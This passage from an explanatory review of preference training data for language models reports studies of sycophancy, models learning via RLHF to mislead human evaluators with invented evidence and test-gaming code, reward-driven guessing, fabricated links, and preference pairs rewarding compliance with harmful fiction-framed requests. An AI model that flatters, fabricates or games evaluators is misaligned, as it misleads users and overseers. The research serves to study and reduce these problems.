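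All four sets raised Nemotron-8B's average on the mathematics benchmarks, which was about 71.1% before training. The right-over-wrong set did best, at 73.0%, and the wrong-over-wrong set did worst, at 71.9%, with the reversed labels in between. On science and other technical questions, the two sets with wrong rejected answers reached 57.26% and 57.09%, while the two with right rejected answers reached 56.72% and 56.63%. Lee and colleagues suggest that learning to avoid flawed reasoning may carry over to other subjects better than imitating correct solutions does, but the differences are tiny.

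DPO can therefore improve this model's mathematics score without reliable information about which answers are right. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of what the model learns from the pairs must lie in the quality of the reasoning, which is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The right-over-wrong and wrong-over-right sets train opposite preferences about correctness, and presumably about whatever usually goes with it, such as careful arithmetic. If the model had mainly learned careful arithmetic, the reversed pairs should have lowered its score. In one of Geng and colleagues' experiments, reversing the preference did lower the score. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 0.4 points when it learned to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B model, and lost 0.7 when it learned the opposite preference.

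Gains in both directions suggest a cause that all four sets share. For instance, DPO on any set of Nemotron-4B's solutions might make the student finish more of its answers within the length limit or box them more reliably. Comparing the length, format and checking rate of the four trained models' answers would help settle this. Chance may also contribute, since Lee and colleagues report no repeated runs and kept the best checkpoint of each run, which can inflate a gain.

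The choice of student also limits how far the result generalizes. Nemotron-8B already solved 91.2% of the MATH problems before training, and Nemotron-4B, which wrote the pairs, solved 93.3%. Even a wrong solution from such a model probably contains much sound reasoning. Correct labels might matter far more for a student that solves a third of the problems, or for one trained on wrong answers from a much weaker model. With one student model, we can't tell whether correctness matters little in general or only for models that are already good at mathematics.

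Lee and colleagues also found that answer pairs don't have to be checked for correctness to improve mathematical reasoning. They trained Nemotron-8B on pairs from DeepSeek-R1 in which a correct answer was preferred to an incorrect one, and separately on unchecked pairs in which a 7B model's answer was preferred to a 3B model's. The gains in mathematics were similar, although SFT on the 7B model's answers made the model worse.

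### Easy pairs, hard pairs and how many to keep

A prompt is hard if the model rarely solves it, while a pair is hard if its two answers are almost equally good. A hard competition problem can still produce an easy pair, for example when one solution is complete and the other stops after two lines. So a developer can drop the easiest prompts, as the OLMo team did before reinforcement learning, and still keep the easiest pairs.

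Researchers disagree about which pairs to keep. Hard pairs, whose answers are close in quality, contain fine distinctions that a model has yet to learn, but their labels are less reliable than those of easy pairs. If raters favour the better answer 55% of the time, 45% of single votes are wrong, compared with 5% when they favour it 95% of the time. Pan and colleagues cite some earlier studies in which large quality gaps worked best and others that favoured moderate gaps. Researchers disagree partly because each study estimates the gap with its own imperfect judge, so a pair may be classed as hard only because the judge was unsure or mistaken.

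Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, removed this problem by assuming an oracle, a reward model that gives the true quality of every answer. Training on easier pairs worked better for reward models, for DPO and for a common reinforcement learning algorithm, especially with smaller starting models. Easier pairs still worked better when the quality estimates were noisy. Training on the easiest 20% of the examples often matched or beat training on the full data set, with a fifth of the compute. These results concern alignment data in general, so they are only indirect evidence about mathematics.

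For reasoning tasks, the benefit of a wide gap between chosen and rejected answers seems to depend on the test. Pan and colleagues kept the chosen answers fixed and changed the gap by swapping the rejected ones. The wider gap added about one point to the chat score and nothing to GSM8K (81.2 against 81.3 in one comparison, 80.5 against 80.8 in the other). Lee and colleagues generated all the rejected answers with a 3B model and took the chosen answers from increasingly strong models, up to 49B. Although all the prompts were mathematical, mathematics scores hardly changed. Science and programming scores went up. The student model had more room to improve in those two subjects, which may explain the difference.

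To find out which kind of gap matters, Lee and colleagues had an AI judge rate each solution from 1 to 5 on five qualities:

- factuality, meaning that the solution uses the values and conditions given in the problem
- strategy coherence, meaning that the overall plan suits the problem
- step coherence, meaning that each step follows from the one before
- computational precision
- signal-to-noise, meaning little repetition or digression

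In one study, researchers built preference pairs in which a 32B model's answer was preferred over a 3B model's. For each quality they measured, they trained on the 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 pairs whose answers differed most in that quality. The best sets of 1,000 pairs raised scores by 2 points on easier mathematics and 2.3 points on harder mathematics. With 5,000 pairs, scores on harder problems were within 0.65 points of the 60% achieved with all 16,500 pairs. Selecting pairs by step coherence worked most consistently, giving the best or nearly the best results across tests and set sizes.

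These results are stronger evidence for using small data sets than for selecting pairs by step coherence. The top 1,000 pairs for step coherence and for strategy coherence overlap by 87%, so the experiment can hardly distinguish their effects. Lee and colleagues also compared their selections with the full set and the untrained model, but not with 5,000 random pairs. Those might have done equally well, since training on 3,500 pairs not selected for reasoning quality raised scores by up to 1.9 points in the test of correctness.

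### Pairs that choose between methods

Pairs can also favour one way of working over another when both lead to the same answer. In *Thinking Preference Optimization*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) used pairs that favoured longer reasoning. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by SFT on about 17,000 long solutions from DeepSeek-R1, which were full of expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "hmm". When further SFT stopped helping, they reused those solutions as chosen answers and had a conventional mathematics model write short ones as rejected answers. Both solutions reached the same result in 8,080 of the 10,080 pairs, so DPO could hardly have been rewarding correctness.

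The model's answers became longer on all five tests, by 11% to 36%. Accuracy rose on four tests and fell slightly on GSM8K, where it was already 93.9%. Yang and colleagues report an 8.6% gain in accuracy, but this figure averages the relative gains on the five tests, and most of it comes from the model solving two more problems on AIME 2024 (8 of 30 instead of 6). The average score rose by 2.1 points, from 55.3 to 57.4.

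The same pairs had mixed effects on a model that DeepSeek had already trained on long solutions. Its MATH-500 score rose from 87.4 to 91.2, but the number of AIME problems it solved fell from 17 to 13. AIME had only 30 problems, so either result could be largely luck. In these experiments, training on the pairs reliably made the reasoning longer but only sometimes improved the answers.

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning How to Use Tools, Not Just When*, trained a model to choose between two ways of using Python. The model can reason in words and use code only for the arithmetic, or it can turn the whole problem into a program. Which way works better depends on the problem. In one example, the model has to compute 1000!/(800! × 2!). Cancelling the common factors by algebra leaves a manageable product, while a program that divides the full factorials fails with an overflow error.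 In another, the model has to find the first ten-digit prime in the digits of π. Testing candidates one by one in the text exhausts the model's context, but a program that scans the digits finds the prime.

They used SFT to teach a 1.5B reasoning model both styles, then ran DPO on pairs in which a teacher model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, had picked the more suitable style. The first two columns of figures show percentages of all problems, before and after DPO. The last column is calculated from those two by division.

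| Test | Answer contains code | Contains code and is correct | Correct among answers with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 72.0 → 80.1 | 70.4 → 77.4 | 98 → 97 |
| MATH-500 | 64.0 → 70.5 | 58.2 → 63.2 | 91 → 90 |
| OpenR1-Math | 66.0 → 72.2 | 55.5 → 70.3 | 84 → 97 |
| AIME 2024 | 26.7 → 50.0 | 6.6 → 26.7 | 25 → 53 |

By the paper's own definition, the rise from 26.7% to 50.0% on AIME is in the share of answers that contain code, although the introduction describes it as a gain in accuracy. Correct answers with code rose from 2 to 8 of the 30 problems. On GSM8K and MATH-500, the model used code more often, but its answers with code were no more accurate than before, much like the invented model that only learned to check more often. On the other two tests, its answers with code also became more accurate, as one would expect if it had learned to pick the right style. The table leaves out correct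 answers without code, so some of the gains may be problems that the model used to solve in words.

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) studied four behaviors: checking results, backtracking from an approach that fails, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. The researchers applied RLVR to a Qwen and a Llama model on a number game. Qwen, which already showed these behaviors, improved much more. Llama caught up after SFT on example solutions that showed the behaviors. Wrong solutions worked about as well as right ones for this SFT if they showed the same behaviors.

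This resembles Lee and colleagues' finding about wrong answers, but the training was different. Here RLVR followed the SFT and rewarded only correct results, so the wrong examples just had to make the habits common enough for RLVR to reinforce. The DPO experiment had no later stage that rewarded only correct results.

### How earlier training shapes the result

The examples a model imitates before reinforcement learning can affect whether its written reasoning is related to its answer. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, studied this in chess, where an engine can grade every move. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by SFT on various data sets and then by RLVR, so they used no preference pairs. One data set gave a position and its best move, with no explanation. Another gave the best line of play for four to six half-moves, followed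 by the resulting change in the engine's evaluation.

SFT on single moves and SFT on whole lines both produced strong players after RLVR. However, the model trained on single moves came to write reasoning that often did not match the move it played, while the model trained on whole lines mostly stayed consistent, and its reinforcement learning was more stable. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that the first model could choose good moves without being able to explain them, and that its text justified them afterwards. They used an AI judge to measure consistency and tested only one starting model. Still, two models with similar scores differed greatly in how far their reasoning could be trusted because their SFT data had different formats.

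Text that looks like good reasoning can also be poor training data. The researchers wrote a program that accurately described an engine's search in plain English, but SFT on this text hurt performance. A small test model soon predicted 71% of the tokens in this text with near certainty, compared with 24% for the lines of play, because most of the text was stock phrases. Small amounts of it were still useful in a mixture, since models trained on nearly all the data types did better than those trained on single moves or lines alone. Practising four chess tasks also worked better than practising one, and gave the model fewer ways to exploit the reward.

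Following Gandhi and colleagues, Dionisopoulos and colleagues also measured how often their models used various reasoning strategies, and found no clear trend among the stronger models. But they could partly predict a model's final performance from its state after SFT. Models did better after RLVR if they already scored higher, mentioned fewer illegal moves and got higher ratings from the judge for their reasoning.

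The starting model may even matter more than the feedback data. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of the two in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, though for polite speech rather than reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two data sets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, using both DPO and PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. They then gave the models situations such as a baker asking about a cake that the speaker thinks deserves two stars out of five. The models chose a reply from eight phrases, such as a plain criticism or a milder "not amazing". From these choices, the researchers estimated how much weight each model gave to informing the listener, to making the listener feel good, and to how the speaker comes across.

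As expected, training on UltraFeedback, which stresses truthfulness and following instructions, led the models to put more weight on information, while training on HH-RLHF, which stresses harmlessness, led them to put more weight on the listener's feelings. But Qwen put more weight on information than Llama with either data set, and training did not make the two models converge. Most of the change happened in the first quarter of training. Murthy and colleagues conclude that the starting model and its pretraining data may have more influence than the feedback data or the algorithm.

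The study's design probably understates the influence of the data. All the PPO runs used the same reward model, which was trained on parts of both data sets, so the choice of data set could affect only the SFT stage and the prompts. Both starting models had already been post-trained by their makers, so the lasting differences between them may not come from pretraining.

Oh and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models with DPO and found that on reasoning tasks, too, the same recipe can have very different effects on different models. A developer who uses a published data recipe on a different starting model therefore can't assume it will bring the same gains, and may need a small trial run to find out.

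## Agreement, overconfidence and guessing learned from the training signal

A judge who compares two solutions to a hard problem may lack the time or knowledge to redo the work, but can still choose by appearance. Correct answers usually sound confident and show their working, so choosing answers with these features picks the better one more often than chance. But the reward model also learns to score these features highly, and training then makes them more common in both wrong and right answers.

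Suppose a judge can check the mathematics in 30% of pairs and prefers the more confident answer in the rest. When a pair contains a hesitant right answer and a confident wrong one, the wrong one wins 70% of the time, so training makes it more likely. Collecting more votes from this judge would only give a more precise estimate of that 70%. If the judge could check 60% of the pairs, the right answer would win 60% of the time and training would favour it. If no better judge is available, a developer can at least drop the pairs this judge can't check.

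### Agreement with the user

The best-known early evidence that human preferences reward agreement comes from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data set. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from it on 23 properties, such as truthfulness and whether an answer matched the user's beliefs. They used these comparisons to predict which answer the crowd workers had preferred and were right for 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, although truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

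No single property changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. But even a 56% win rate implies a reward gap of 0.24, and training with β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of the model giving an answer with that property by 11. A model that endorsed a user's mistake in 10% of its answers would then do so in 55%, unless the reward for truthfulness offset this increase.

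Sharma and colleagues also tested five chat assistants of the time. The assistants praised solutions to math problems more when the user claimed to like or have written them. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often gave up correct answers, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. On factual questions, a tentative wrong suggestion from the user lowered accuracy by up to 27%.

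It is less clear how much of this behaviour came from the preference data. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model already showed them when that stage began, so pretraining and SFT probably contributed. When the researchers used Claude 2's preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, two of the three forms they measured became rarer. The OLMo 3 measurements described earlier are more direct evidence, since agreement more than doubled during the DPO stage.

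Sharma and colleagues tested how a preference model and crowd workers judged answers to 266 misconceptions, where each answer either corrected the user or convincingly agreed. Claude 2's preference model chose the agreeing answer over a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation to the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it chose the agreeing answer 45% of the time. Crowd workers, who could not look anything up, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

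In a further test, a model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 answers to each misconception, and the preference model selected the one it scored highest. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected answers were sycophantic. A perfect preference model would have reduced this to about 25%. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the preference model selected a sycophantic answer when a truthful one was available. In such cases, the preference model is the limit, and more prompts or more candidate answers will not help.

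### When agreeing is right

Data can teach a model to agree with users even if every label is correct. Suppose users propose an answer to the pencil problem, and 90 out of 100 propose 39, which is right. A perfect judge will prefer the answer that agrees with the user in 90 of the 100 pairs, so a reward model that has not learned the arithmetic can still predict 90% of the labels by rewarding agreement. Choosing data in which half the users propose 48 would fix this, because agreement would no longer predict which answer the judge prefers.

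Real preference data contain many users who are right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to score how much each answer sided with the user in three sets of human judgements. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries. The gap was often largest where the user's claim was valid.

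The three groups of raters differed most when agreement was inappropriate. When a user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore recommend recruiting more representative raters and rebalancing the data by whether the user is right. They did not test this by retraining a model on rebalanced data. Their data also cover conversation in general, so they provide little evidence about how often users are wrong in mathematics.

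Replacing people with an AI judge can still teach a model to agree inappropriately, depending on the judge's instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning with an AI judge whose grading rules either emphasised or played down values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Emphasising these values raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points after 1,000 steps. The effect is modest, given that the researchers had searched for values likely to produce it.

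### Proofs of false theorems

In mathematics, a user can be wrong about the problem itself. A model asked to prove the false claim that Mia has 48 pencils left should object, but it may write a "proof" instead. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) is a harder version of this test, built from 504 problems from 2025 competitions. An AI model turned each problem into a plausible false statement, and an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist checked and refined it. An AI judge, which agreed with human labels 95% of the time, counted a response as sycophantic if the model failed to notice the flaw and tried to prove the false statement.

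All ten models tested did this often, from 29.0% of the time for GPT-5 to 70.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1. These were leading models in 2025, so newer models may well have different rates.

Some of the false proofs reflect a lack of ability. GPT-5 accepted 47.7% of the false versions of proof problems it could not solve in their original form, but it also accepted 21.5% of the false versions of problems it could solve. For Qwen3-235B, the figures were 83.5% and 55.6%. DeepSeek-V3.1's overall rate fell by 34.1 points when it was told to check the statement first, so the model could often detect the flaw but did not do so by default. Most of this gain came from responses that proved the correct theorem without telling the user about the mistake.

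AI judges have trouble with these proofs too. Petrov and colleagues had Qwen3-235B write four responses to each problem and pick the best one itself. This lowered its rate of false proofs by only 8.6 points, although the four responses contained a better one much more often than that. A developer who used such a judge to label preference pairs would often mark a false proof as chosen. But for altered problems, the developer already knows the statement is false, so the labels don't have to depend on the judge's mathematical ability.

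Better data alone brought a small improvement. Petrov and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B by SFT on examples that were mostly its own good responses to false statements. Its rate of false proofs fell from 55.6% to 51.0%, and the share of original problems it solved rose from 33.4% to 37.9%. They did not report a test with preference pairs, which could have used the false proofs as rejected answers. We also can't determine from the benchmark where the behaviour came from, because all the models had gone through several kinds of training. RLHF may have taught them to agree, or they may have learned from ordinary exercises that every statement they are asked to prove is true.

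### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update

The crowd workers in Sharma and colleagues' test judged other people's misconceptions. Chatbot users rate answers to their own questions, so the person who holds a mistaken belief is also the one who rates the answer correcting it.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy down. It calls this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other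 changes.

OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations, which include mathematics and coding, generally looked good, and the users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But a trial based on whether users like the answers has the same bias as thumbs-up data, so it could hardly have revealed the sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update, then began withdrawing it on 28 April.

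OpenAI published no accuracy figures, so we don't know whether the update made GPT-4o worse at reasoning tasks. A normal mathematics test would not have shown a new tendency to agree, because its questions don't include a user's opinion.

A different selection of ratings might have helped. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the data did contain useful information. However, a user who is pleased with a wrong answer will rate it highly until they discover the mistake. OpenAI admitted in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Collecting ratings later would at least give users time to find out whether the answer was right.

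### More convincing, but no more correct

A model can also win approval for wrong answers by arguing for them better. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known answers. In the first, a 7B model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, another 7B model wrote programs for difficult coding problems.

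The researchers trained both models with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. For the question-answering task, they used two reward models in separate runs, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general votes in Chatbot Arena. For the coding task, they had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This reward agreed with human judgements almost as well as the evaluators agreed with each other.

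Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after reinforcement learning without knowing which were which, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. Approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, but correctness hardly changed. The table gives the evaluators' error rates. The last column shows how often they approved a wrong output on problems that the model got wrong both before and after reinforcement learning.

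| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | All judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators did worse than chance. They used their full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on programs after training than before, so they were not being careless.

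On the question-answering task, the models became better at inventing evidence and at defending a wrong choice consistently. In one case, the trained model made up economic statistics to support its answer, and the evaluator accepted them. On the coding task, wrong programs became harder to read but passed the tests evaluators were likely to write. One such program passed all of its evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The program from before training failed the first test the evaluator tried but passed 58.3% of the full set.

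Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward based on whether the answer was actually correct. This improved correctness, and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. The better training signal removed much of the effect, so reinforcement learning itself was not the problem.

That signal is harder to provide where no answer key exists. A developer can reward only the programs that pass a full set of tests, and a final-answer checker can do a similar job for mathematics, but an essay or an open-ended proof still needs a judge who can find the error. Giving raters more time may not be enough, because the task-specific reward model had learned from people with no time limit. The experiment used small models, and its passages were about 5,000 tokens long, too long to read properly in three minutes. The evaluators might have made fewer mistakes with shorter texts or better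 tools.

### Confidence and guessing

Judges may also prefer confident answers to ones that express doubt, though there is less direct evidence for this than for a preference for agreement. Wen and colleagues cite *Human Feedback is Not Gold Standard* (2023), by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, as evidence that people approve flawed answers if they sound assertive. This doesn't quite show that people mark down an honest "I'm not sure". But only differences in reward affect training, so a bonus for the assertive answer has the same effect as a penalty for the hesitant one. Bhalla and colleagues' experiment with altered Dolci data showed that a model can learn overconfidence from training answers that display it.

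A model can learn to guess even when the judge is unbiased. In RLVR, a model with a 5% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.05 for guessing and 0 for saying "I don't know", so training makes guesses more common.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured this effect by training four models with RLVR on about 40,000 competition problems, all solvable. They then gave the models problems that lacked necessary information or made no sense, and instructed the models to reply "I don't know" if they did not know the answer. Training made all four models refuse less often. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on unsolvable word problems fell from 30% to 8%.

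The remedy was to have an AI model rewrite some of the training problems to make them unsolvable. The program gave 1 for "I don't know" on these problems and 0 for any other answer. The table compares training on solvable problems alone with training in which 10% of the problems were unsolvable. The accuracy columns are averages calculated from the results of five tests of solvable problems.

| Model | Refusals on unsolvable word problems: solvable training only | With 10% unsolvable | Accuracy on solvable problems: solvable training only | With 10% unsolvable |
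|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 52.8% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 53.4% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 49.4% | 47.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 33.8% | 31.8% |

Three of the models learned to refuse, but their accuracy fell by 2 to 3.6 points. The smallest, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, refused regularly only once 30% of the problems were unsolvable. It may have said "I don't know" too rarely for reinforcement learning to reward the behaviour, as with the model that almost never checked its work.

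The reward also explains some of the loss of accuracy. Let p be the chance that the model's answer is right, and u the chance that the problem is unsolvable, given the features the model can detect. Answering earns an average reward of p and refusing earns u, so training favours refusal whenever u is greater than p. The model can therefore learn to refuse hard but solvable problems that look as if they might be unsolvable. Unnecessary refusals can't explain all of the loss, because Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B also lost accuracy without learning to refuse. Most of its loss came from a test of only 40 problems, so some of it may be due to chance.

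For a problem that is clearly solvable, u is zero, and even a wild guess earns more on average than a refusal. The new data therefore reward the model for recognising broken problems but not for declining sound problems that are too hard for it. To encourage that as well, the developer could deduct c points for a wrong answer. A guess would then earn p − c(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). With c = 1, the model would do best to answer only when its chance of being right is above 50%.

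Shi and colleagues found that training on unsolvable mathematics problems also taught a model to refuse unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens live. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 9% of these questions after training on solvable problems alone, and 99% when a tenth of the problems were unsolvable. They take this as a sign that the model had learned to reason about the limits of its knowledge. But all their answerable test questions were mathematical, so they could not tell whether the model had also started to refuse factual questions it could have answered.

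Here a better choice of data removed most of the effect without a better judge, because the program could mark answers to both solvable and unsolvable problems. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, about 13% of the rewritten problems were not properly unsolvable. Preference data that ranks "I don't know" above an invented answer could serve the same purpose, though Shi and colleagues did not test this.

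### Falsehoods among the chosen answers

General-purpose preference data can also make a model less truthful, even when the chosen answers are better than the rejected ones. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) trained four models of up to seven billion parameters on about 100,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. They used SFT on the chosen answers, then either DPO or PPO with a reward model. They tested the models on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 multiple-choice questions about facts and common misconceptions. Accuracy fell by 25% on average, and SFT caused most of the decline.

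SFT never uses the rejected answers, so most of the harm can't have come from the preference for one answer over another. The results for toxic language suggest a simpler explanation, which is that SFT trained the models to imitate bad answers the raters had chosen. Raters tended to pick the less toxic answer, but 5.7% of the chosen answers were still highly toxic by an automatic measure, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. SFT could have taught the models false answers in the same way whenever both answers in a pair were wrong or the rater preferred the wrong one.

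The researchers also asked the models whether they agreed with stereotypes about groups of people. The share of "yes" answers rose from under 40% to over 80%, again mostly because of SFT. Li and colleagues suggest sycophancy as the cause. The models may also have learned to answer "yes" more often whatever the question, which testing them on true statements would have revealed. The same data made the models better at recognising immoral actions on a separate test.

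None of these tests involves much reasoning, and the models are old and small, so the study gives only indirect evidence about mathematics. Its results do suggest that developers can improve training with little extra work by checking the chosen answers for errors before using them for SFT. They can keep the remaining pairs for preference training, where a flawed answer can still be useful if the alternative is worse. In mathematics, a program can do much of this checking. For claims about the world, the developer again needs a judge who knows the facts or has time to look them up.

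## Predicting what a preference data set will teach

A preference data set can consist entirely of correct answers and still teach a model to write more or hedge less, if the chosen answers are longer or hedge less than the rejected ones. Checking the chosen answers for errors doesn't reveal these differences. Developers can look for them by comparing the chosen and rejected answers before training, which takes much less compute than training a model and finding out afterwards.

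### Counting differences within pairs

The easiest method is to count features of the answers in each pair. A short program can measure the length of both answers and search them for bold text, headings or phrases such as "I'm not sure". Agreement with the user is harder to search for, but an AI judge can label it. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) describes a program that measures the length, variety of vocabulary and sentiment of both answers, then uses these measurements while training a reward model.

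A pair provides evidence about a property only if its two answers differ in that property. The table shows invented counts for a sample of 1,000 pairs. If a property had no connection with which answer was chosen, each of the n pairs that differ in it would be like a coin toss. The share of those pairs in which the chosen answer has the property would then fall within 98/√n percentage points of 50% about 95% of the time.

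| Property | Pairs that differ in it | Chosen answer has it | Rejected answer has it | Chosen answer's share | Range expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 950 | 570 | 380 | 60% | 47–53% |
| Bold text | 500 | 300 | 200 | 60% | 46–54% |
| Hedging phrase | 400 | 204 | 196 | 51% | 45–55% |
| Agreement with the user | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60% | 36–64% |

Length, bold text and agreement each have a 60/40 split, but the split for agreement could easily be noise. The developer should label more pairs before deciding, because a real 60% win rate would multiply the odds of agreeing by about 58 with β = 0.1.

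Testing many properties also produces false positives. Out of 100 properties unrelated to winning, about five will fall outside the range by chance, so it's worth repeating the count on fresh pairs.

Even when an imbalance isn't due to chance, a different feature may be causing it. Suppose that in 400 of the 500 pairs that differ in bold text, the answer with bold text is also longer, and it wins 260 times (65%). In the other 100 pairs, the answer with bold text is shorter, and it wins only 40 times. The longer answer usually wins in both groups, so length probably explains most of the apparent preference for bold text. The model may still learn to use more bold text, because answers with bold text are usually longer. Correctness can cause the same problem in mathematics. Solutions that include a check are more often right, so a developer who wants to know whether checking itself is preferred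 should separately count how often the solution with a check wins when both answers are right.

### Reading the model's own features

Bhalla and colleagues developed a method to find differences that nobody has specified in advance, which counting cannot do. They work with Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the results because, according to its *Predictive Data Debugging*, it is building the method into Silico, its platform for designing models.

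The method starts with the model that DPO is about to train, here Llama-3.1-8B after SFT on the Dolci data. The researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on its activations, the numbers inside the model as it processes text. An SAE splits these activations into features, many of which people can interpret, and this one has about 65,000. A single feature can be very narrow, perhaps responding to bold text in one markup language but not another, so the researchers sort features that tend to activate on the same texts into 814 groups.

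They then run both answers of each pair through the model and note which features fire on more than 1% of an answer's tokens. Suppose a group contains ten features related to refusal. If six of them pass this threshold in the chosen answer and two in the rejected one, the pair's refusal score is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4. A negative score means the rejected answer shows more signs of refusal.

Next, the researchers group pairs with similar content into 512 sets, using the features of both answers together and ignoring which one was chosen. Two pairs about violent stories can therefore end up in the same set even if the chosen answer is a refusal in one and a story in the other. They can then check which kind of answer the labels in that set usually favour.

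For each set of pairs and each feature group, the researchers compare the average score inside the set with the average elsewhere. If the refusal score averages −0.3 for violent stories and +0.1 elsewhere, the difference is −0.4, which suggests that these pairs teach the model to refuse such requests less often. Chosen answers may be longer and so activate more features of every kind, and subtracting the average elsewhere corrects for this. The subtraction also cancels out any preference that is equally strong throughout the data, so simple counts remain useful for detecting those preferences.

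With more than 400,000 combinations of sets and feature groups, some will show large differences by chance. Bhalla and colleagues calculate each difference separately on two halves of the data and discard it if the signs disagree. About half the combinations with no real effect would still pass this check. But the researchers also rank the remaining combinations by the smaller of the two differences, which favours large effects that appear in both halves. An AI model writes a description of each set, and the researchers read examples to check it.

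A second version of the method selects the pairs whose prompts most strongly express some topic, then tests how the difference between their chosen and rejected answers compares with that difference in the rest of the data. This helps when the same behaviour is good in one context and bad in another. For example, a developer may want to reward refusals of dangerous requests, but rewarding refusals of harmless requests for advice would make the model less useful.

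### What the R² of 0.9 measures

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues took prompts from Dolci and sampled answers from Llama-3.1-8B before and after DPO. They measured how much each feature group's activity changed and compared this with the change they had predicted from the pairs. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the measured changes (R² = 0.9) with the first version of the method, and 58% (R² = 0.58) with the version that starts from prompts. Prediction is harder for the second version because a typical prompt topic makes up only about 0.1% of the data, or about 260 pairs.

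Goodfire presents the R² of 0.9 as a measure of how well it can predict "which behaviors DPO will amplify or suppress", but the test only measured how well it predicted changes in feature groups inside one model, on prompts from the data set that the model trained on. A few large changes can produce a high R² even if the predictions miss many small ones, so the figure doesn't mean that the method correctly predicts 90% of behaviours. A change in features also doesn't indicate how much a reasoning score will change. To judge how much the SAE adds, we would need to know how well simple counts of length and format predict the same changes.

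### What the method found in Dolci

The clearest finding is that DPO on Dolci made the model more willing to comply with harmful requests on standard safety tests. Dolci contains many pairs in which the prompt presents a harmful request as fiction, the rejected answer refuses, and the chosen answer complies. In one example, the user asks the model to act as a rogue AI in a made-up world without ethics and find a drug dealer. Compliance also rose in two OLMo models trained on Dolci and in a 70B Llama model trained on the Tülu 3 preference data. DPO also improved the models by making them less likely to refuse harmless requests, so part of the effect may be a general decline in refusals.

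The version that starts from prompts turned up narrower problems:

- When users asked for resources on sensitive topics, the trained model gave many more links, and almost all of them were invented.
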